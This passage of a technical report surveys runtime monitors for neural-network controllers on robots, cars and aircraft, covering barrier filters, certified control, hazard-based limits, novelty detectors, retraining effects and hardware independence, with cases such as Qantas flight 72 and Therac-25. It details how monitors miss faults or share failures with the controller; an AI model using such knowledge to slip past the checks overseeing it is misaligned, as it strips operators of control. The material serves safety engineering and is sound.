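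In *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, Agarwal (2026) applied a barrier filter to π0.5, the robot action model that several of the monitoring studies used. The filter surrounds the gripper, wrist and forearm with five ellipsoids and keeps them away from another ellipsoid around an object the arm should not touch. 99% of checks take at most 2.2 milliseconds. In simulations with stationary and moving objects, the share of attempts that disturbed the object fell from 65.6% to 27.3%, with no significant change in how often the robot completed its task. A real arm touched the object in 3 of 16 attempts with the filter and 11 of 16 without it.

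The remaining collisions show how far a working system can be from the theory. The mathematical guarantee assumes a stationary object, exact measurements and continuous correction, while the real filter estimates the object's position from camera images and updates it every fifth step. When Agarwal gave the filter the object's exact shape and motion in one of the simulated conditions, collisions fell only from 22.4% to 18.4%, so errors in perception explain just part of the problem. The filter also approximates how the arm's links move, and leaves the elbow and upper arm unguarded. If no command satisfies all the constraints, the filter lets the controller's original command through. A safety device should instead switch to something known to be safe.

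### Making the controller supply the evidence

A look-ahead check needs the locations of obstacles. For a car or a mobile robot, finding them may require a large vision network, which is as hard to verify as the controller. In *Certified Control*, Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021) argue that a conventional monitor for a self-driving car cannot have all three of the properties it needs: being simple enough to verify, intervening only when necessary, and catching danger across a wide range of conditions.

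Snow makes it hard to write a check that is both simple and accurate. A lidar sensor measures distance by bouncing laser light off objects, and snowflakes reflect it too. If a simple monitor braked whenever 10% of the reflections came from nearby, it would stop for snow on an empty road. With a 90% threshold, it could miss a motorcycle. Telling snow from motorcycles takes more complicated software, which is harder to verify.

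Their solution, certified control, moves that work to the controller. With each proposed action, the controller sends the monitor a certificate containing sensor readings that show the action to be safe. The sensor signs its readings cryptographically, so the controller can choose which ones to include but cannot invent any. To show that the road ahead is clear, it submits lidar points from beyond the car's stopping distance. Each point proves that light travelled that far without hitting anything. The monitor makes three checks:

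- Every point is at least as far away as the stopping distance.
- The points extend across the full width and height of the lane.
- No gap between neighbouring points is larger than a set size.

If all three hold, no object both wider and taller than the permitted gaps can be within the stopping distance. The controller can leave out snowflakes, because enough points remain between them. If it leaves out a real obstacle, the pattern has a hole and the monitor rejects the certificate.

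Jackson and colleagues tried this on a one-tenth-scale model car, with confetti for snow and plastic cables for fallen branches. The monitor accepted certificates that excluded the confetti. When the researchers altered the controller so that it misclassified the cables as snow, the monitor rejected the controller's certificates. The monitor had 32 lines of code, while the controller's side had 2,162, including libraries. The researchers proved the monitor correct by hand.

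The signature should also cover the time of each reading, since a stalled controller could otherwise keep submitting old evidence of a clear road. Other weaknesses are harder to fix. The monitor cannot tell a paper bag from a rock of the same size, and a tall, thin post can fit between the points. If the controller fails to put together a good certificate, the car will stop even on an empty road. The scheme also depends on accurate sensors, so a lidar unit that reports false distances can defeat it.

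Certified control suits a learned controller only if some part of the controller can produce the evidence. A network that turns camera images directly into steering or torque produces no intermediate result that could serve as evidence, so its designers would need a separate program to search the sensor data for proof that each command is safe. That program can be complicated, because a mistake in it can cause a needless stop but cannot make a correct monitor accept an unsafe command. However, many robot tasks have no proof as simple as a clear line of sight; for example, it is hard to say which sensor readings would show that a grip on a wet glass will hold.

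### The price of context

The more a check takes into account, the more it tends to share with the controller it supervises.

| Check | What it reads | What it usually shares with the controller |
|---|---|---|
| Watchdog | A pulse | Nothing else |
| Range and rate limits | The command | Nothing else |
| Actuator residual | The command and the actuator's response | Sometimes the response sensor |
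| Context rules | The command and the state of the plant | Sensors on the plant |
| Look-ahead or barrier | The same, plus nearby obstacles | Sensors, and often the software that interprets them |
| Certified control | The command and signed evidence | Sensors, but not the software that interprets them |

When a monitor shares inputs or hardware with the controller, one failure can disable both, much as false data misled both channels of the flight control computers on Qantas flight 72. Agarwal's filter runs on the same computer as the robot's network and relies on a camera that the network also uses, so a crash or a blocked lens could remove the protection just as the robot begins to act unsafely. In 6 of 624 simulated attempts, the software that identifies the hazard picked the wrong object, and the filter guarded that object instead.

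Giving the monitor its own sensors removes part of the overlap. Jackson and colleagues suggest a version of certified control in which the controller only specifies where to measure, and the monitor takes the readings with its own sensor. The monitor would still not need software to interpret a scene. For the artificial pancreas, a second glucose sensor would protect against a fault in the first, but not against anything that affects both, such as a shared calibration error.

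Learned software can add context without weakening the guarantee if it cannot approve commands. In *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026) have a network propose several actions, which a learned model ranks by predicted risk and progress. A fixed check, written for the particular robot, decides which actions the robot may carry out. In simulation, the ranking raised task success by 7 percentage points compared with the fixed check alone. A bad prediction cannot make the check allow a forbidden action. However, the check still relies on a correct model of the robot and a correct estimate of the free space around it, which an unexpected load in the gripper or a blind spot in a sensor would undermine.

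A designer can also combine checks, placing those that have the least in common with the controller closest to the actuator. On a robot arm, a barrier that uses cameras could run alongside the network, while a small device at the motor drive enforces limits on torque and speed. If the camera fails or the barrier finds no solution, the arm may still hit someone, but the torque and speed limits restrict how hard.

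## Handling learned behaviour nobody foresaw

Engineers can list in advance the ways a valve may stick or a sensor may fail, but not the mistakes a learned controller will make. They can, however, list the forms in which a mistake may reach the monitor. The table sorts unexpected behaviour by these forms and includes behaviour that is new but not a mistake.

| What reaches the monitor | Checks that respond | Checks that stay silent |
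|---|---|---|
| Commands out of range | Range limit | Watchdog |
| Commands in range but erratic | Consistency of plans; rate limit if the jumps are large | Watchdog, range limit |
| Smooth commands, wrong for the situation | Context rules, look-ahead, effect monitor | Watchdog, range and rate limits, actuator residual |
| Slow drift | Fixed limits, cumulative tests | Rate limit, limits refitted to recent data |
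| New and harmless behaviour | Limits based on past behaviour, wrongly | Limits based on hazards |

### One case of each

Out-of-range commands are the easiest to catch. In *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026) doubled the speed commands from a small rover's neural network, which had been at most 1 m/s. A 1 m/s range limit would have caught the first command above that speed, whatever the cause. The rover had no such limit on open ground and began to weave.

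Erratic commands can pass both a range limit and a rate limit if each command is within range and no single jump is too large. In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) had a robot arm fold a rope into a pretzel shape, then twisted the rope so that it bent differently. Their check samples a batch of possible plans from the network and measures how scattered they are.

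The check measures scatter by entropy rather than variance, because a robot may have several good options. Suppose half the plans pass 9 cm to the left of an obstacle and half pass 9 cm to the right. Every plan is sensible, but their standard deviation is 9 cm. Plans spread evenly over a 20 cm strip centred on the obstacle have a standard deviation of only 5.8 cm, even though many of them hit it. When the plans are sorted into ten 2 cm bins, the entropy is 0.69 for the first set and 2.3 for the second, so entropy correctly rates the second set as more scattered.

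On the rope task, this check raised its correct alarms after 13% of the maximum running time on average, compared with 44% for a check for unfamiliar camera images. The faster check, like Sentinel's consistency check, needs sampled plans from the controller's computer. A device at the motor drive could instead count reversals in the command, much as the A380's monitor counts threshold crossings.

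A laboratory robot that pours hydrochloric acid into sodium hypochlorite, the active ingredient of bleach, releases chlorine gas. The movement may be identical to pouring acid into an empty flask, so range, rate and actuator checks do not flag it. *LabGuard* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to translate written laboratory rules into checks that block such a pour. Each check specifies the substances, the actions it covers, the forbidden condition and the response. Each check also needs an accurate record of what every container holds.

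In simulation, the full system reduced unsafe events to 23.8%, from 39.5% when an untuned model translated the rules. Poor translation may cause many of the remaining events, since the full system recovered the exact condition for only 23% of rules from unfamiliar sources. An engineer would need to review each translated rule before relying on it.

A limit that moves with slow drift cannot detect it. Suppose a gripper squeezes 1% harder each week because its network compensates for worn pads. A fixed limit 20% above the original force trips after 19 weeks. A limit 20% above the average of the last four weeks never trips, and after a year the gripper is squeezing 68% harder. A rate limit doesn't trip either, because the force changes so little from one command to the next.

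The last case is a success. Google DeepMind (2018) described a learned system that controlled cooling in Google's data centres. Over nine months, its improvement in energy efficiency grew from 12% to around 30%. The system surprised an experienced operator by producing colder water than normal in winter, which reduced the energy needed for cooling. A monitor that compared commands with past practice could have blocked the behaviour that made the system useful.

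### Limits from hazards and limits from habit

A limit based on past commands can work very badly for a new strategy. Suppose the old controller's water temperature commands followed a bell curve with an average of 7 °C and a standard deviation of 0.5 °C. An engineer sets the lower limit at 5.45 °C because only 0.1% of past commands were colder, which is equivalent to using the 99.9th percentile for a quantity that is dangerous when high. In winter, the learned controller starts issuing commands that average 5 °C, with the same spread.

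A second engineer starts from the hazard. Water freezes at 0 °C and can burst a pipe, so the engineer adds a 3 °C margin for sensor error and cold spots in the equipment.

| Lower limit | Where it comes from | Old commands blocked | New commands blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.45 °C | Past commands | 0.1% | 82% |
| 3 °C | Freezing point plus a margin | Practically none | 0.003% |

Loosening the first limit hardly helps. A limit that only one past command in 10,000 had crossed would still block 61% of the new ones. The past commands don't show where the danger begins, so a limit set at any percentile of them would be in the right place only by luck.

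Limits based on usual behaviour also pass any dangerous command that resembles a routine one, such as swinging the arm across a bench while someone leans over it. Limits should therefore come from the hazard analysis, with a recorded reason that an assessor can challenge.

Google's cooling system used limits of this kind. According to CFOtech's *Google reveals AI system taking charge its data centres*, software checked the learned system's actions against safety constraints that the data centre's operators had set. Google also narrowed the range in which the system could optimise, and expected to widen it as the technology matured. A temporary limit like this is reasonable while engineers are still checking their list of hazards, provided they have a plan for removing it.

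The best argument for basing limits on past operation is that the list of hazards may be incomplete. Suppose the second engineer thought of freezing but forgot that colder pipes can collect condensation and drip onto electrical equipment. The 3 °C limit would let this happen, while the 5.45 °C limit would probably prevent it, though nobody chose it for that purpose. The plant has survived the conditions it operated under in the past, including dangers that nobody identified, so a comparison with those conditions may be the only protection against a hazard missing from the list.

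Rules that software learns from a plant's operating records are weak protection. The review *Cyber-Physical Systems Security* (2025) distinguishes them from rules that come from the plant's design. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026) describes an audit of learned rules on a water treatment testbed, where they flagged only 13 to 16 of 36 recorded physical attacks. They missed attacks on stages without sensors and attacks that stayed within normal variation. Rules from the design would also work poorly where there are no sensors, but the result shows how much harm can occur while the data look normal.

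A monitor can reasonably block commands that exceed hazard-based limits and respond more mildly to commands that are only unusual for the system, such as by slowing it down or alerting a person. Each unusual command can then lead to a review of whether the hazard list is missing something.

Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, note that most safety filters are built around one fixed set of failures, so adding a hazard means redesigning or retraining the filter. They trained a single filter that takes the safety requirement as a written sentence. It reduced violations, but only partly handled requirements absent from its training. Giving the written requirement to the controller instead is no substitute, since they found that safety instructions can have little effect on the actions of current robot models.

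### A pendulum and a rover

Nesti and colleagues tested hazard-based monitors on two machines run by neural networks. The first was a rotary pendulum, a rod that swings freely from the end of a motor-driven arm. The network had to keep the rod upright. It had 769 parameters and had learned by trial and error in simulation.

The monitor did not judge the network's commands. Every 2 milliseconds it took the angles and speeds of the arm and the rod, four numbers in all, and combined them into an instability index:

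index = xᵀPx

Here x is the list of four numbers, measured from the balanced position, and P is a fixed table of sixteen weights. The index is zero when the pendulum is balanced and grows as it moves away. The researchers chose P so that, according to their model, a simple backup controller could recover the pendulum from any state with an index below 1. The backup took over when the index reached 1 and returned control to the network once the index fell below 0.1. Calculating the index took less than half a microsecond. A separate check detected when the network's outputs stopped arriving on time.

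A researcher triggered the monitor by pushing the pendulum. The network's response drove the pendulum towards falling, the backup caught it, and the network then resumed control. The index depends only on the pendulum and the backup, so nobody had to predict that the network would handle that push badly.

In this report's terms, the pendulum had an effect monitor, which worked because the rod could not fall far in 2 milliseconds. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge a gap in the guarantee, because one bad command could in principle carry the pendulum beyond recovery before the next check. A strict design would therefore calculate the next state rather than test the present one. They left out that calculation because computing time was short and their recoverable region was conservative. In simulations that varied the model's parameters by 5%, they found no case where the backup failed from a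 state on the edge of that region.

The rover drove along a corridor about two metres wide. Its monitor received lidar distances ten times a second, measured straight ahead and at 45 degrees to each side. It allowed any speed in open space, at most 1.5 m/s in an outer zone near an obstacle, and at most 1 m/s in a closer zone. If the rover came closer still, the monitor stopped it until a person approved a restart. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor commanded a stop within one 100-millisecond lidar cycle.

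The researchers then doubled the network's output to imitate a cyberattack. The rover still reached the end of the corridor without an emergency stop, because the monitor reduced its speed near the walls. On the straight stretch, the rover weaved from side to side, probably because the network had never driven that fast in training. The monitor handled both the scaling error and the weaving it caused without identifying either.

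The doubled output also broke an assumption behind the monitor. The researchers had made the side zones small so that the rover would not keep stopping in a narrow corridor. They considered this safe because the network could never command more than 1 m/s, which was no longer true once its output doubled. The rover did not crash, but its protection at the sides depended partly on the normal behaviour of the controller that the monitor was meant to guard against. A separate 1 m/s range limit would have kept the assumption true.

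These demonstrations show that such monitors can work on real machines, but not how often they would fail.

### Detecting unfamiliar situations

A detector that warns when the controller is in an unfamiliar situation can complement hazard-based limits. One common design uses two small neural networks. Engineers give the first random weights and never change them, then train the second to reproduce the first one's outputs on data from successful runs. The two networks' outputs are close on similar data and differ more on unfamiliar data, so the size of the difference indicates how unfamiliar a situation is. Römer and colleagues feed both networks the controller's internal encoding of its camera images rather than the images, because unusual encodings are a better sign of trouble.

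*RC-NF* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates how probable the combined motion of the robot and the object would be in a successful attempt at the given task, and gives less probable motion a higher score. In one simulated test, the robot moved a book smoothly towards the wrong compartment of a desk organiser. On the scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the detector achieved 0.97, while three large vision-language models achieved between 0.49 and 0.53. The detector's result fell to 0.81 when it wasn't given the task.

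#### Setting the threshold

Engineers usually set the threshold from successful runs alone, because deliberately causing failures can be dangerous. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) uses the same method as Sentinel, with a threshold that 90% of the recorded successful runs never exceed. If conditions stay the same, about one in ten new successful runs will cause a false alarm. A robot that completes a task every minute would have about six false alarms an hour.

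The number of recorded runs limits how rare false alarms can be. If the threshold is the highest score in n successful runs, the chance that the next successful run exceeds it is 1 in n + 1. With ten runs, the number Römer and colleagues used for each real task, the false-alarm rate can be no lower than 9%. Fifty runs can reduce it to 2%, and a rate of one in a thousand would take 999 successful runs.

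*Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) uses a threshold that varies during the task, which suits scores that normally rise and fall. It describes its error rate as approximate because it omits the correction for small samples. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) warns that hardware wear, sensor drift and changes in the surroundings weaken the guarantee on false alarms. The guaranteed rate therefore does not predict how often the detector will interrupt a robot that is coping well with new conditions.

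#### Speed

The detector by Zhou, Zhu and colleagues responds in under 100 milliseconds on an Nvidia RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card. According to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026), supervisors built on vision-language models run about once a second, while the loops that enforce physical limits run about 100 times a second. The faster detector could help protect against collisions if there is enough distance to brake, but a supervisor that runs once a second is better suited to checking whether the task still makes sense.

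#### Why unfamiliar does not mean dangerous

*EqC* (2026) notes that robots often fail in ordinary conditions because an object slips, something blocks the camera's view or small control errors build up. Detectors of unfamiliar scenes can miss these failures. They can also interrupt runs that would have succeeded, because a robot may cope well with a scene it has never encountered. In tests by Römer and colleagues, one such detector passed only 24% of successful runs.

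The paper's system raises an alarm only when the camera images are unfamiliar and the network's plans are also scattered. The paper compares this rule with one that raises an alarm on either sign alone, using several kinds of threshold. The table gives averages over five tasks, with detection time as a share of the longest permitted run.

| Alarm requires | Threshold | Failures detected | Successful runs passed | Detection time |
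|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both signs | Varies with time, cautious | 72% | 84% | 47% |
| Both signs | Varies with time, sensitive | 91% | 65% | 30% |
| Either sign | Constant | 93% | 43% | 20% |
| Either sign | Varies with time, sensitive | 100% | 5% | 2% |

Requiring both signs removes many false alarms but delays the warning. Even then, the sensitive version interrupted 35% of successful runs, far too many for a device that stops the machine at every alarm. Römer and colleagues suggest that an alarm on either sign may be preferable when a failure could injure someone. The last row shows an extreme case of this, in which the detector flagged nearly every run almost immediately.

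Another approach is to train the detector on failures as well as successes. *SAFE* (2025) does this with internal signals from robot models, and criticises novelty detectors for treating any departure from past successes as a failure. A detector trained on both can ignore harmless novelty, but its training data contains no examples of new kinds of failure.

A situation that is unfamiliar to a learned controller may not look difficult to an engineer. In *RADICS* (2021), Wheatman, Chen and colleagues trained a network to control traffic lights in a simulated grid, with 500 cars an hour entering on each of eight roads. They then cut the flow on seven of those roads to 100 an hour. Although there was less traffic to manage, the average speed under the network fell from 6.2 to 3.4 m/s. A simple timer kept traffic moving at 5.9 m/s in the same conditions.

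A monitor that switched to the timer when the average speed fell below 4 m/s raised the overall average during the disturbance to 4.7 m/s. Adding a second monitor, which forecast the network's performance by simulating the next 100 seconds of traffic, raised it to 5.1 m/s. The forecast gave an earlier warning, but Wheatman and colleagues kept the speed monitor because a forecast can be wrong or traffic can change too quickly. Their approach assumes that no single decision can cause a disaster, so they say it is probably unsuitable for self-driving cars.

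### What to set again after retraining

Retraining can quickly change a network's behaviour without changing the physics of the machine. Limits based on the machine therefore remain valid after an update, unlike those based on the old network's behaviour.

| Check | After an update to the network |
|---|---|
| Watchdog | Keep, unless the network's update rate changes |
| Range and rate limits from hazards or machine ratings | Keep |
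| Range and rate limits from past commands | Set again |
| Actuator residual | Keep the model, recheck the threshold |
| Context rules | Keep the rules, recheck any fitted thresholds |
| Look-ahead or recoverable region | Keep, if the plant and backup controller are unchanged |
| Consistency of plans | Set again |
| Unfamiliar inputs or internal signals | Train and set again |

The pendulum monitor's limits, for example, can stay the same when a new network takes over, because the recoverable region depends on the rod, the motor and the backup controller. But the detector that reads the controller's internal image encoding may become useless after an update, because the same scene can produce different numbers.

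Some checks fall between these two. An actuator model still describes the same motor, but a network that makes sharper movements can expose model errors that the old threshold was not set to allow for. In the artificial pancreas, the rule against lowering insulin when blood sugar is high and rising would still apply with a new controller, but engineers would need to retest its fitted threshold.

An update can also change the effect of a command. If engineers retrain an arm's network for a stiffer inner loop, the same target angle produces more torque, so an old limit on target angles becomes too loose, while a limit on torque still works. They would likewise need to recalculate the rover's side zones if a retrained network could command 2 m/s. Engineers should therefore record every assumption they make about the controller when setting a limit, and check the list at each update and whenever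 the machine gets a new tool or task. A heavier tool changes how the machine responds even if the network stays the same.

*Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) measured how much an unannounced change can harm a detector that nobody updates. On recorded runs of four robot models, the detector's score for ranking failures above successes within a task fell from 0.62 on the original task to 0.536 after a change of task or model version. A score of 0.5 is chance level. The paper proposes recalculating only the detector's last layer after each run, using one label for whether the run succeeded. The updated detector ranked failures better than the fixed one for all four models.

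Such a detector learns about a new kind of failure only after the failure has happened. That is acceptable for a dropped cup but not for an injured person. Continuous updating could also make the detector accept slow drift as normal, as with the worn gripper. An assessor would also have approved only the original version, not the later ones. A self-updating detector can still call for help or request a slower speed, but the limits that protect people should change only when an engineer changes them and tests the result.

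## Building the monitor as separate hardware

A well-chosen limit gives no protection if the fault that causes a bad command also disables the check. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine of the 1980s, ran entirely under software control. Its designers left out many of the hardware interlocks and kept nearly all the safety checks in that same software. According to Computing Cases' *System Safety*, earlier models had used software mainly to make manual operation more convenient.

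*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six known accidents between June 1985 and January 1987 in which the machine gave massive overdoses, causing deaths and serious injuries. An older model, the Therac-20, had a related software error, but its independent protective circuits kept that error from harming patients.

A hardware interlock restores this protection only if it works without the software. In *The Therac-25*, written thirty years after the accidents, Leveson observes that software often controls the remaining hardware backups. A relay that opens only on command from the controller's program will stay closed if that program freezes.

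### What the monitor needs of its own

A monitor should share as little as possible with the controller. The table gives an example of what can go wrong with each thing they might share.

| Shared part | Event that can defeat both |
|---|---|
| Processor | One program freezes or takes all the processing time |
| Memory | The controller's program overwrites the monitor's limits |
| Clock | The clock stops or slows down |
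| Power supply | The voltage drops |
| Sensors | A false reading makes a dangerous command look right |
| Design team or specification | Both programs contain the same misunderstanding |
| Compiler or other design tools | The tool puts the same error into both programs |

A shared clock is easy to overlook, but it can hide a fault from the monitor. Suppose a watchdog allows 50 milliseconds between pulses but takes its timing from the controller's clock. If that clock slows to half speed, the pulses arrive half as often, but the countdown also takes twice as long, so the watchdog never trips.

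Duplicate sensors can fail together too, for example when their wires touch. Car engineers guard against this by giving the two sensors different voltage curves. If one sensor on an accelerator pedal always produces twice the voltage of the other, a short circuit that forces both wires to 2 volts gives two contradictory pedal positions, whereas identical sensors would have given matching ones.

A separate design team protects against design mistakes rather than breakdowns. A learned controller and a handwritten monitor differ greatly in design, but the same engineers may have written both the controller's reward function and the monitor's limits. If they overlooked condensation on cold pipes in the reward, they may overlook it again in the limits. A second team that does its own hazard analysis is more likely to notice it.

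The monitor also needs its own way to cut off the controller's commands. A stop message is useless if the controller has crashed. Resetting the controller is better but may not be enough, because some motor drives keep following the last command while the controller restarts. The safest place for the cutoff switch is after the controller, where the controller's software cannot hold it closed.

Designers often arrange the switch so that the motor has power only while the monitor keeps sending a signal. A broken wire or a failed monitor then stops the motor, which suits machines that are safe without power. Wires can also get stuck at one value. To catch this, Intel's *AN 999* (2024), a design example for a motor drive, sends a signal over two wires as opposite values, and the receiver detects a fault if the values match.

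### How shared failures limit the benefit

Suppose a controller fails dangerously once in 1,000 hours and its monitor misses 1% of those failures. If the monitor never fails along with the controller, a dangerous failure gets through once in 100,000 hours. Now suppose that 5% of the controller's failures also disable the monitor. Engineers call these common-cause failures. The rate becomes

unprotected failures = controller failures × (shared fraction + (1 − shared fraction) × missed fraction)

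With these numbers, that is 0.001 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01), or about one in 17,000 hours. Common-cause failures make the system about six times as dangerous as in the first calculation.

| Failures that disable both | Hours between unprotected failures, monitor misses 1% | Same, monitor misses 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1% | 50,300 | 91,000 |
| 5% | 16,800 | 19,600 |

Suppose a controller fails once every 1,000 hours on average, 5% of those failures also disable its monitor, and the monitor misses 1% of the rest. Undetected failures then occur about every 16,800 hours on average. Cutting the monitor's misses to a tenth lengthens this interval by only 17%, and even a perfect monitor would extend it only to 20,000 hours. Reducing the share of failures that disable both from 5% to 1% triples the interval without any improvement to the monitor's check. A designer with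 a reasonably good check may therefore gain more from a separate power supply or sensor than from a better detection algorithm.

The 5% in this example is an assumption, and a real figure is hard to get. Common-cause failures are rare, so a new machine may have none on record. A team that overlooks a shared part will also leave it out of the estimate.

A monitor can also fail on its own without anyone noticing. Suppose this happens once in 100,000 hours on a machine that runs continuously, and technicians test the monitor once a year. A failure then goes undetected for half a year on average, so the monitor is out of action about 4.4% of the time. Even with no common-cause failures, an unprotected failure would occur about once in 19,000 hours. Daily tests would reduce the monitor's time out of action to about 0.01%.

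### A second chip in a car

Carmakers have used a three-level monitoring scheme called E-Gas since the 1990s, when they began to replace the cable between the accelerator pedal and the engine with electronics. A working group of the German car industry developed it. Texas Instruments (2023) recommends it as a trusted design that can suit other systems, and describes the levels as follows:

1. Level 1 performs the main function, such as calculating how far to open the throttle.
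2. Level 2 checks level 1's result, using a selected set of quantities.
3. Level 3 uses an additional external device to check that the first two levels are working correctly.

Levels 1 and 2 usually run on the same microcontroller. *EGAS Architecture Concept*, an engineer's summary of the scheme, explains that the external device tests this microcontroller with questions and can trigger a shutdown independently. To answer, the microcontroller must do a calculation whose result the device can check. If the device sends a question every 20 milliseconds and shuts the system down after three wrong answers in a row, it takes up to 60 milliseconds to respond to a fault. That would be well within the 0.98 seconds that the car with the one-degree steering error took to reach the edge of its lane.

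A correct answer is better evidence than a heartbeat pulse, because the pulse would have continued through most of the effective faults that Tedeschi and colleagues injected into their chip's sequencing circuit. But the questions test only the circuits needed to answer them, so if a network runs on a separate accelerator, some questions would have to use that accelerator.

In an E-Gas design for a robot arm, the network would be level 1 and a torque limit or a context rule could be level 2. Level 3 would detect a broken microcontroller, but it wouldn't check whether 60 newton-metres was a safe torque. If a fault corrupted both the network's output and the stored torque limit, the microcontroller might still answer every level 3 test question correctly. Designers can reduce this risk by testing the memory or moving the torque limit to the external device. Texas Instruments warns that designers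 who combine several checks on its chips must consider failures that affect more than one check.

E-Gas also includes a test of the shut-off paths in every driving cycle, which can reveal hidden failures like those in the calculation above. The shut-off must keep working if the supply voltage drifts. The monitoring should be simple enough to build as a fixed-function chip, which would also make it easier to verify.

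### Separate channels on Qantas flight 72

The Airbus A330's flight control computers separate control from monitoring more fully than E-Gas does. According to the ATSB, the command and monitoring channels in each computer have their own processors, memories, power supplies and input and output circuits. The channels run on unsynchronised clocks, so they sample their inputs at slightly different times. Different teams wrote the software for the two channels, and Airbus installed the computers in separate parts of the aircraft.

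But both teams worked from the same specification, and both channels used readings from the same three flight data units. On Qantas flight 72, those two shared elements were enough to make the monitoring fail.

The specification used the average of units 1 and 2 as the angle of attack. When a false reading of 50.6 degrees from unit 1 passed the comparison between units, the computers averaged it with the true 2.3 degrees from unit 2 and got about 26 degrees. Two automatic protections then pushed the nose down. The protection against stalling moved the elevators by 4 degrees, and the protection against pitching up at high speed added 6 degrees. For about 1.8 seconds, the pilots' sidesticks had no effect on the aircraft's pitch.

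The monitoring channel disagreed with the command channel only because the two had sampled the false angle reading at different times. Neither had detected that the reading was false. The resulting difference between their calculations lasted long enough to trip the monitor, but the elevators had already moved by then.

The trip transferred control of the elevators to a second computer, which used the same algorithm and the same data units. The aircraft pitched down again 2 minutes and 41 seconds after the first pitch-down. The error was in the specification both computers shared, so switching computers did not solve the problem, as it would have if the first one had been broken.

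Airbus had judged it extremely improbable that two data units would fail in the same way at the same time. The accident happened with only one faulty unit, which the ATSB found had probably attached the label for one quantity to the value of another.

The accident shows that separate processors and programming teams cannot make up for a shared error in the specification. It doesn't show that paired channels are a poor design, since this was the only known case in over 28 million flight hours on the A330 and A340 in which the flaw made an aircraft pitch down. A monitor with its own limit on how fast the elevators may push the nose down in cruise might have reduced the harm without identifying the false reading, but it would have had to allow the nose-down movement needed to recover from a real stall.

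### Programmable logic between controller and actuator

A field-programmable gate array, or FPGA, is a chip whose circuits engineers can configure after manufacture. An FPGA can run a check as a dedicated circuit, with no operating system to crash and no need to wait for the controller's processor.

*Trustworthy Embedded Computing for Cyber-Physical Control* (Lerner, 2015) describes TAIGA, a system that uses separate hardware to protect controllers from malicious software. TAIGA monitors everything the controller sends and receives, using hardware that the controller's processor cannot access, and overrides any command that violates the system's specification. A full version can also use a model of the plant to predict a violation and act before it happens. Lerner compared TAIGA to a mechanical interlock and tested it on a robot and a motor controller.

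The developers wrote the monitor in C, analysed the code mathematically and used a design tool to turn it into a circuit. The analysis would not catch an error that the tool introduced. Once installed, TAIGA accepts authenticated changes to some of its limits, within fixed ranges, but no new code. An engineer could adjust a torque limit when an arm gets a heavier tool, but an attacker who stole the password could not raise the limit beyond its fixed maximum.

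TAIGA depends on an accurate specification and does not protect against physical tampering. Lerner implemented one version on a single chip that contains both a processor and programmable logic, and another on two such chips. The monitor is less separate from the controller in the single-chip version, because a power failure or overheating could affect both.

*Enhancing Trust in Autonomous Systems without Verifying Software* (2019), also from Virginia Tech, applies a similar design to a commercial drone without physically changing it. Each rule is written in linear temporal logic, a notation for what must hold at every moment or eventually, and has its own monitor on an FPGA. The monitors take over only when the drone breaks a rule, and then keep enforcing the correction. They may use the same sensors as the drone's software, in which case a false position could mislead both, as the false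 angle did on flight 72.

### Isolated areas on one chip

Separate chips add cost, weight and wiring. A cheaper option is to reserve part of the controller's own chip for the monitor. *Janus* (Longari, Jannone and colleagues) did this for industrial robots with TrustZone, a feature of many Arm processors that divides the chip's memory and connections into a normal area and a secure one. Software in the normal area cannot read or change anything in the secure area.

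The robot's control program runs in the normal area and the monitor runs in the secure one. At fixed intervals, a secure timer interrupts the control program and starts the monitor. The monitor receives the position and current readings directly from the sensors, so a corrupted control program cannot alter them. It uses a model of the arm to calculate the motor torque needed to produce the arm's motion. If that torque differs too much from the expected torque, the monitor stops the motors.

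Longari and colleagues tested the check on a simulated two-joint arm that followed four paths for 10 seconds each. The table shows the results for the simplest version of the check. The last column gives the arm's largest deviation from its path before detection, or during the whole run if the monitor missed the attack.

| Change to the controller | Paths where detected | Detection time | Largest deviation |
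|---|---|---|---|
| Position reading shifts suddenly | 4 of 4 | 0.01 s | 0.2 mm |
| Motor torque stuck at 30 newton-metres | 4 of 4 | 0.15–0.27 s | 22 mm |
| Control gains changed tenfold | 3 of 4 | 0.07–3.13 s | 23 mm |
| Position reading drifts, faster | 2 of 4 | 0.06 s | 281 mm |
| Position reading drifts, slower | 1 of 4 | 2.57 s | 140 mm |

A version that added up the residual over time detected some of the attacks that this one missed, although one detection took 9.38 seconds. The runs without an attack produced no false alarms, but the researchers had set the thresholds on the same four paths to ensure this. They consider slow attacks a limited threat to physical safety. That seems optimistic for a robot near people, since an arm that is 28 cm off course could hit someone.

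Each check took 1.408 milliseconds when measured on a real circuit board, including 0.012 milliseconds to switch between the two areas. Isolation therefore added less than 1% to the time, but the whole check takes too long for a control loop that runs every millisecond. The monitor would have to run less often, which delays detection, or use a faster chip.

Janus protects the monitor from the controller's software but not from most hardware faults. The control program and the monitor take turns on the same processor, with the same clock and power supply, so a failure in any of these stops both. Janus also accepts the target positions that a higher-level controller sends without checking whether they are safe. If a neural network supplied a dangerous target, Janus would check only that the arm followed it correctly.

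Other chips have a physically separate section for safety. NVIDIA's 2026 robotics platform, Halos for Robotics, runs on a computer module with one. NVIDIA says this "safety island" is physically isolated from the main processors, with its own power, clocks, and inputs and outputs. That claim doesn't come from an independent test, but if it is accurate, the island could keep working when the main processors crash or lose power, which the secure area in Janus could not. Agility, which makes the humanoid robot Digit, is building the platform into its system for detecting people.

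A robot's monitor needs more than this hardware to be independent. If motor commands go straight from the main processor to the motor drives, the island needs a switch on that path. It also needs trustworthy sensor data. NVIDIA offers a design that uses cameras mounted around the workplace, which could help when the robot's own cameras fail. But interpreting those images takes another AI system, which is much harder to verify than a torque limit.

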